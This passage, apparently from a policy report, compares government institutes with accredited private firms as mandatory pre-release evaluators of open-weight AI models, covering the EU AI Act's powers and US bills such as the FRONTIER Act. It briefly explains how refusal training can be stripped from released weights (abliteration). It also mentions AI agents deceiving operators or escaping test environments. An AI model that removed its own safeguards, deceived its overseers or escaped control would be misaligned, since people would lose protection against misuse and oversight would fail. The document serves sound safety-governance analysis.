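# Government institutes or accredited private firms as mandatory evaluators of open-weight AI models

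## What a mandated evaluation of an open-weight model is

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware, train it further and share copies. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface (API). People often call open-weight models "open-source", although strictly that term also covers the licence and the code and data behind the model.

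A mandated evaluation would require the developer of a powerful open-weight model to let an outside evaluator test it before the weights go online. The evaluator could be a government body or a private organisation that a government has approved.

As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom makes a developer wait for an outside evaluation before publishing weights. The EU comes closest. The European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release since 2 August 2026, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Signatories to a voluntary code of practice also commit to using external evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is no riskier than an earlier safe one or a search finds no qualified evaluator. In the United States, the executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance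 or permit for releasing a model, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

An evaluation tests the model itself. In the summer of 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) describes how the centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. To check the set-up, it reproduced two of the benchmark results that Z.ai had reported. One capability test then gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scored how far the model got towards a working attack on each. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, against 38% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.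 In separate tests of its safeguards, the model refused most cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. CAISI reported these measurements without giving the model a pass or fail.

An audit checks whether a developer's practices and claims meet a standard. The clearest example is an Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026, which will require large developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and report whether it has substantially complied with the law's duties, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Because the audit is yearly, a developer could publish a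 model's weights months before the auditor arrives. Two California laws signed in September 2026 similarly define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

The vocabulary is not settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for private auditing of the leading AI companies, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. It defines an audit as a combination of the two that draws on non-public information. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, uses the looser phrase "third-party assessment" for independent testing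 by outsiders with their own methods, but also for replicating a company's tests, reviewing how the company designed them, and reviewing the reasoning that leads from results to a release decision. A developer could therefore satisfy a law that required only a "third-party assessment" by showing an outsider its documents, so a law meant to secure a test of the weights has to require one explicitly.

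Certification is a formal statement that a product meets a standard, usually one that it must meet before it goes on sale. For example, a regulator certifies the design of a new airliner before airlines may fly passengers in it. It is doubtful that an AI evaluation can support such a statement. The UK's AI Security Institute judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. The institute wrote that before February 2025, and methods have developed since. But the Frontier Model Forum reports that technical standards for testing the most dangerous capabilities do not yet exist, and without them there is nothing to certify a model against. A mandate could still require the test and leave the decision about release to the developer or to a regulator.

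In accreditation, a public authority, or a body acting for one, confirms that an evaluator is competent and independent enough to do the work, and can later withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" above it, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. New California laws take a step towards accreditation by creating a state register of auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems and models, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. A federal discussion draft would have the US government license IVOs, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

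### Why open weights are a special case

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can delete the original file but not their copies. If the maker of a closed model discovers a dangerous flaw after launch, it can retrain the model, put a filter in front of it or switch it off. Brundage and colleagues note that testing by the UK and US government bodies has found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. If such testing misses a flaw in an open-weight model, later versions may be better, but the flawed version remains in circulation.

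Models gain abilities after release, as other people build new tools around them or find better ways to prompt them, and the AI Security Institute lists such outside advances among the reasons to test a model again. A worrying retest can lead to changes in a closed model, but for an open one it can lead only to a warning and to preparation elsewhere. An evaluator working before publication therefore has to estimate what a determined user could get out of the model some months later. The institute conceded in the same early document that it had "a long way to go" before its elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, came close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve.

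Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and surround it with filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The filters run on the server that hosts the model, so a user who hosts it privately can leave them out. The trained refusals are in the weights themselves and take slightly more work to remove. One method, known as abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. CAISI acknowledged in its report on GLM-5.2 that its safeguard tests measured only how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting, which gave a lower bound on the ease of misuse, and that it tested no version with the refusals removed. The refusal rates in that report are useful for comparing models, but they are a weak guide to what a hostile user would face. The measurements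 of raw capability are more useful for that purpose. An evaluation designed for open weights would also measure tamper resistance, meaning how well safeguards survive when someone modifies the model.

The developer also cannot monitor later use. A company that serves a closed model sees incoming requests, so it can spot a customer who is assembling an attack and close the account. Businesses that host open-weight models for others can do some of this for their own customers, but the original developer cannot see what happens on a private machine. This weakens legal duties that depend on the developer's knowledge. For instance, the Illinois deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns enough to believe that one has occurred, but the developer of an open-weight model may never learn of the incident, or may learn of it from the news.

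All of this makes the test before release more important, but open weights also make evaluation easier, because after publication every evaluator has full access to the model. CAISI needed no permission from Z.ai to examine GLM-5.2. It had to test the closed American models in the same report through the companies' APIs, and for three of them its capability tests used versions with the outer safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. Brundage and colleagues restrict their auditing proposal to closed models partly because they designed it to overcome access problems that open weights do not always present. An outsider with the weights and enough computing power can test the model without anything more from the developer, but the weights do not include training records, internal test results or minutes of the meeting that approved the release.

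The evaluator therefore needs the developer's cooperation, or legal compulsion, only before publication. That period would have to be long enough for the evaluation. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model came out. The AI Security Institute's early estimates were one to two weeks for a round of automated tests, including quality checks and reporting, and several weeks for a deep assessment in which experts attack the model or volunteers attempt tasks with its help. A mandate would require this work to be done before release, and the developer would bear the delay.

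### The two candidates

Three government bodies are the obvious public evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, has been building its testing team since November 2023. Its American counterpart was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (Leong, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026). The centre belongs to NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, and tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 these developers included Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S.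 ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The EU AI Office, by contrast, is a department of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act places extra duties on the most capable of these, which it calls models with systemic risk, and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the duties also apply to open-source models in that class.

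The private candidates are few and varied. METR, a US non-profit, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research tests models for deception and the covert pursuit of goals. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, SaferAI rates how companies manage risk, and UL Solutions is a long-established company that tests product safety. Staff from all five contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for a private auditing sector, in part so that society need not rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. Some contributors work for organisations that would gain business from the proposal, so although their argument may still be right, it needs support from other sources.

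### Four yardsticks

Government institutes and accredited private firms differ most in technical depth, legal authority, independence and capacity. An evaluator that lacks any one of these can fail even if it is strong in the others.

Technical depth is the ability to find out what a model can do. For open weights, that includes modifying the model as an attacker would and knowing enough about weapons or hacking to recognise a dangerous answer. The AI Security Institute argues that state evaluators have an advantage because they can draw on national security information. The advantage may vary between countries, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's remit as leading unclassified evaluations, in coordination with defence and intelligence agencies.

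An evaluator's legal authority can include separate rights to obtain the weights before publication, to delay publication while it works, and to prevent publication if the results are bad. A legislature can grant these powers directly to a government body. A private firm ordinarily has only the powers its contract gives it, so the law has to require the developer to hire an evaluator and hand over the model.

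An evaluator is independent when it is free from influence by anyone with an interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors free from both commercial and political influence. Private evaluators tend to be exposed to commercial influence, since they usually depend on developers for fees and future work. Political influence tends to be the problem for government evaluators, because ministers decide their budgets, leadership and even their names.

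Capacity is the number of models that an evaluator, or the whole sector, can test properly in the weeks available. It depends on staff, computing power and secure premises. The Frontier Model Forum finds that few third-party organisations can yet do rigorous and secure assessments. As an association of developers, it has some interest in a cautious estimate, but advocates of mandatory testing also allow for this shortage. The think tank interface, which wants the EU to require third-party assessment by default, would still exempt a developer that had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor.

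## What government evaluators can legally require

Of the three government evaluators, only the EU AI Office has legal power over developers. The British and American institutes test unreleased models by agreement, so a developer can legally refuse testing and publish its weights immediately. Several proposals in Washington would give the American centre, or the department above it, stronger powers over release than the EU has.

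### The UK AI Security Institute

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and Parliament has given it no statutory powers. It cannot demand an unreleased model or a company's internal documents, hold up a release or fine anyone.

The UK AI Security Institute's access to models rests on a political understanding. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and leading companies accepted that governments should have a role in testing the next generation of models before release. The companies included Meta and Mistral AI, which both published open weights. Companies were slow to comply at first, and Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not let the institute test a model before launch.

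Cooperation has since gone much further. In July 2026 the institute ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with important safety filters switched off, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). An evaluator can hardly do this with a closed model without the developer's help. Such cooperation would remain valuable under a mandate, because a law can compel a company to hand over a model more easily than it can compel engineers to explain how to get the best performance from it.

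In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government said it intended to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. No such law has followed. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

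That order makes some sense, because most of the developers concerned are based abroad and a company that disliked strict British rules could leave Britain out of a launch. This reasoning applies better to closed models than to open ones, because published weights reach British users whatever the developer decides about the British market. Until an agreement or a law exists, the institute can only ask to see weights before release.

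### The US centre and the unpublished framework

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. In May 2026 CAISI renegotiated both agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Testing continued and grew under President Trump, although Axios notes that observers had expected CAISI to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration.

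The agreements give the centre access, but it has no statutory right to a model or to documents, and it cannot stop a release or impose a fine. The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although its officials have recently been reporting informally to the White House.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a separate process. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. They did not include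 the centre that holds the testing agreements. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model is covered.

Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August 2026, but they did not publish it. Nolan pieced together its contents from press reports and people familiar with the process:

- A developer may hand over a covered model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible.
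- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and even the developer's own employees have limited use of it.
- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

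The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmark than for the definition of a covered model or the length of the review, because a published list of dangerous cyber tasks could help attackers and let developers train for the test.

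Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending it to these models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), defends the exemption by arguing that closed and open models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically would produce paperwork without equal protection. These differences are a reason to test open-weight models differently, but they do not explain why the government should not test them before release.

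The exemption also has drawbacks for open-weight developers. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved, and companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model.

### Is the American scheme licensing in all but name?

Although the June order disclaims mandatory licensing, critics on both the left and the right describe the result as licensing. Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street called it a "de facto licensing regime" made in private. Conner gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

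Conner concludes from events in the weeks after the order that the export controls on Anthropic act as an implicit threat to every developer that receives a "voluntary" request. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied the controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

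By contrast, Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* describes the order as continuing the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation over mandates. A licensing system normally makes it unlawful to release a model without a permit, and no American law does that. The government imposed the June controls under export law, before the framework existed. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

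The sceptics are right about the law, but they rely too heavily on the disclaimer, which limits only what one section of the order authorises. The government keeps its other powers, including export controls, so a company that watched Anthropic lose access to its own market has good reason to treat a request almost as an instruction. Yet the company does not get the protections of a real licence, such as published criteria, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. Conner asks Congress to supply some of these protections, including mandatory disclosure and judicial review, and would apply them to restrictions on open-weight models too.

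The same pressure would probably not work as well on open weights. US export rules generally do not apply to software and technology that a company has already made public. The government would have to act while the weights were still private, so it would need to know that a release was coming. A framework that excludes open-weight models gives it no regular way to find out.

The administration has asked companies to bring in private auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

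### The EU AI Office

The AI Office's powers formally belong to the European Commission. Four articles of the AI Act set out these powers, which range from requesting documents to imposing fines.

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider (a company that places a model on the EU market) for the documentation the Act requires it to keep and for any further information needed to assess compliance. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation includes the developer's own evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand.

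Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model itself in two cases, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The first is when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to judge whether the provider is complying. The second is when the Office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In the second case, the Office can begin testing without first receiving insufficient information.

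EU law already allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission, not the developer, chooses the experts, and they must have no ties to any AI provider.

To evaluate a model, the Commission may request access to it through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API would let an evaluator query the model but would not normally allow the modifications needed to measure tamper resistance. The article does not mention weights, but "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to cover a copy of them, although a developer might contest that reading.

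Under Article 93, the Commission may then request that a provider take steps to comply with its duties, or reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If a company offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

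Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to supply information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is a serious sum for a small open-weight laboratory. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

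The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. These enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled, although the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. It is too early to judge the powers by results, because they are only four months old in December 2026 and there are several stages between a first request and a fine.

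For open-weight models, the main weakness of the Commission's powers under the EU AI Act is that opening an evaluation does not delay release. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model with systemic risk in three weeks. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the Act's computing threshold, so the AI Office should have some warning. The Office can then request documents and access, and open an evaluation, but the developer can publish in the meantime. If it does and the evaluation later finds a severe danger, the Commission can require a recall, but the developer can remove only its own copy. To be effective, a restriction under Article 93 would have to come before publication, when the Office may not yet have the findings to justify it.

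### Proposals for direct government testing

US legislators have proposed several times to let the government block the release of AI models. A 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have barred advanced systems from interstate and foreign commerce until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

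OpenAI published its own plan on 2 June 2026. It would make the US centre a permanent institution with its own funding. Once the centre had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. The centre would examine each model's capabilities, the strength of its safeguards and the remaining risk. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the centre's findings and its own response. The law would set a deadline for the evaluation. If the centre missed it, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

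*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, identifies the deadline as the weak point. A missed deadline means automatic permission, so the requirement depends on the centre's capacity and is weakest when the centre is busiest. The centre took 22 days to assess the open-weight model GLM-5.2. As a rough example, if the law allowed 30 days and the centre could manage one such assessment at a time, two models submitted in the same week would take 44 days in total, and the developer of the second could release it before the centre had finished assessing it.

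Khan notes that a draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects this to be too little to pay for classified computing facilities and scarce experts, whom industry pays more, while the computing needed to run the tests is comparatively cheap. The proposed remedy is either to match funding to the workload or to give an evaluator that misses its deadline a limited extension, instead of allowing the model's release. A law could also keep OpenAI's deadline for closed models, which a developer can still fix after launch, and allow extensions only for open ones.

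OpenAI's plan gives the centre no veto. It relies on embarrassment before release, since the developer must disclose what the centre found, and on legal liability afterwards. Khan considers this workable for most risks but weak for catastrophic ones, because liability does not undo the event. Khan also acknowledges a respectable argument that leaving out the veto avoids placing a single government censor between a company and publication. That concern is especially strong for open weights, where publication resembles sharing research, but it has to be weighed against the fact that publication cannot be reversed.

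OpenAI also proposes that the centre certify private assessors to review the largest developers periodically. Khan questions the need for them. The US government uses accredited private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to handle. Khan argues that with about five frontier developers, government testing could start sooner and would avoid having companies pay their own assessors. A mandate that also covered open-weight developers somewhat behind the frontier would apply to more companies, and Khan accepts that a mix of government and private assessment may be reasonable as the number of models grows.

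Eight days after OpenAI's plan appeared, Anthropic took a different view of the veto. It proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Only the power to block would be useful for open-weight models.

The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to a full mandate for government testing. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November 2026 and the draft text on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, FRONTIER and MONITOR, would leave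 the testing to independent verification organisations.

Evaluators working inside a company that releases open-weight models would know about a planned release long before the public did, and they could work on the weights without the developer sending a copy outside. They could also become too close to the people whose work they judge, a familiar risk wherever inspectors work permanently on a company's premises.

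The bill is also stronger on enforcement than OpenAI's plan. It includes civil penalties and what Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared, routine testing would have begun around June 2028. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model but would often have to decide without the evaluations the rest of the bill is meant to provide.

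Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out a looser framework on 7 October 2026. NIST would write safety standards, which would have to address open-source models explicitly, and both the government and third parties would test models continuously. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggested that tests related to biological or nuclear weapons may need national security expertise, while private testers may be well suited to checking whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. The framework has no legislative text or settled enforcement method, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties as possibilities.

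The record of such proposals gives reason for caution about their chances of becoming law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The political setting has changed since then. Hashim and colleagues report that all three of the main House and Senate bills now include a power to block dangerous models, but only SAFE has support from both parties, with just one Republican backer.

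The table sets out the powers that each body has in December 2026 and those that each proposal would create.

| Body or proposal | Access to an unreleased model | Documents | Delay or block release | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | By agreement only | By agreement only | No | No |
| CAISSI | By agreement only | By agreement only | No; the Commerce Department used export controls on two closed models in June 2026 | No |
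| EU AI Office and Commission | Yes (Article 92) | Yes (Article 91) | No automatic delay; the Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |
| OpenAI's plan | Yes, for the most capable models | Developer publishes the findings and its response | Delay until the evaluation ends or the deadline passes; no power to block | Penalties not specified |
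| Draft SAFE AI Act | Yes, through evaluators inside companies | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary | Civil penalties |
| Cantwell framework | Yes, through continuous testing | Disclosure of risks and incidents | Not settled | Not settled |

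## How private evaluators would be licensed or accredited

The SAFE AI Act would put government staff in charge of testing. The rival bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license private organisations to assess developers, and each organisation could propose its own methods.

### The theory of regulatory markets

In April 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcome it wants, for example that no model should give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. It would then license private regulators that it believes can secure this outcome, and require each developer to hire one. The regulators would compete on method, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed. Hadfield and Clark argued that legislatures and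 agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to the public.

Some later versions made the scheme voluntary. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that a developer could choose to submit to a licensed private body and in return gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users did with its models. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a model law built on IVOs. This protection would be valuable to open-weight developers, who cannot supervise their users. But developers that expected to fail the assessment could stay out, as could foreign developers with little to fear from American courts.

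The FRONTIER Act is closer to the original idea because it would make assessment compulsory for the largest developers. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in its defence that technical standards written into a statute soon go out of date. He also expects a market to attract former engineers from AI companies, veterans of the insurance industry and experts from AI safety institutes. Evaluators would build track records, and slow or incompetent evaluators would lose clients. The threat of losing a licence would deter biased or shoddy work.

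Competition improves methods only if somebody can tell a good evaluator from a bad one. A developer can easily see how fast an evaluator works and what it charges, but it is much harder to see whether the evaluator would have caught a catastrophic danger, since a strict evaluator and a lax one may both go for years without a disaster. The government therefore has to judge evaluators' methods, at least in part, rather than just set an outcome and wait for results. Hadfield and Clark's doubts about officials' expertise apply to that task too.

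### Getting and keeping a licence

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, shows what this judgement would involve. Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A revised text followed in late November, but the July text already sets out a complete licensing procedure.

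A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system and would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan covering:

- the benchmarks, metrics, technologies and methods it would use to judge a developer's management of catastrophic risk;
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had carried it out;
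- how it would keep its methods up to date as models and companies change;
- any subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone who would do the work.

The rules would also require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue, and to audit their staff and leadership for ties to the AI industry. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had shown it was independent of the industry, and that "every element" of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Expert panels on particular risks could advise on the decision.

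The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Mitigation is acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, given the probability and size of both.

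That standard leaves IVOs wide discretion. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring benefits worth $500 million a year, and that a serious attack using the model would cost $100 billion. An IVO that estimated the annual chance of such an attack at 1 in 10,000 would calculate an expected loss of $10 million a year and find the risk acceptable. An IVO that estimated the chance at 1 in 100 would calculate a loss of $1 billion and object. Both could have run the same tests on the same model, because a capability test does not measure how many people will try to misuse the model. The Under Secretary could narrow such differences by setting minimum requirements for assessments, which the bill directs the office to do.

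The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if they found that its plan was materially misleading, or that it had seriously failed to follow the plan, lost its independence or breached its other duties. They would also have to revoke the licence if technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable risk mitigation. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, but that the developer had failed to act.

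This exception gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing, because a favourable report on a dangerous model would put its licence at risk. That threat matters more because the bill would shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The threat is also more credible for open-weight models, because any competent researcher can download the weights, remove the safeguards and show that a favourable report was wrong. That evidence would come too late to recall the model, but it could stop the same evaluator from approving another.

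### Access, reports and emergency orders

Each "very large" developer, a class the bill defines by revenue and spending, would choose and hire a licensed IVO. The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the work. It could impose only security rules narrowly designed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, and a developer that withheld access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

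The access clause does not mention weights, although the bill's passage on what states may no longer require lists access to "model weights, training data, source code". If an IVO wanted to retrain an open-weight model as an attacker would, it could reasonably argue that "systems" and "all other information" cover a copy of the weights. A clearer clause would avoid a dispute that could take up the weeks before a release. The IVO could hire specialists for parts of the work, such as a laboratory with expertise in biological weapons, but would remain responsible for the result.

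An IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to soften a finding before officials saw it. The lead assessor would have to sign a statement that the report was accurate and that the IVO was qualified and free from conflicts of interest. If new information or a change in a model overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would also have to file a supplemental report, which, like a regular report, would start a series of deadlines.

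| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer | At least every six months | Within 7 days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer holds |
| Developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
| IVO gives an opinion on whether that is adequate | Within 7 days of the reply | Within 7 days of the reply |
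| Developer files its response and the IVO's opinion with the Under Secretary | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days of receiving the report |
| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Not specified |

These deadlines apply only to replies, so a developer could meet every one of them without repairing anything, by describing what it intended to do. The Under Secretary's rules would have to specify when corrective action was mandatory, so the effect of an unfavourable report would depend heavily on how the office wrote those rules.

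The bill would allow the Under Secretary's office to order an extra, or "ad hoc", assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, to check that a developer had taken corrective action, or to monitor a significant change in risk. The power to reproduce findings is an important check on the private evaluators, because an official who doubted a favourable report could have the work repeated.

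If an IVO decided that a model's poor safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, although the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would require written findings and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

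A breach could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could bring up to ten years in prison. The bill's penalties are much tougher than those in Article 101 of the EU AI Act, which provides only for fines.

The emergency clause would also limit the government by becoming the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as critics suspect the government did when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. It could still try to justify them on other grounds, but a developer could ask the court to examine whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

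### Releases between reports

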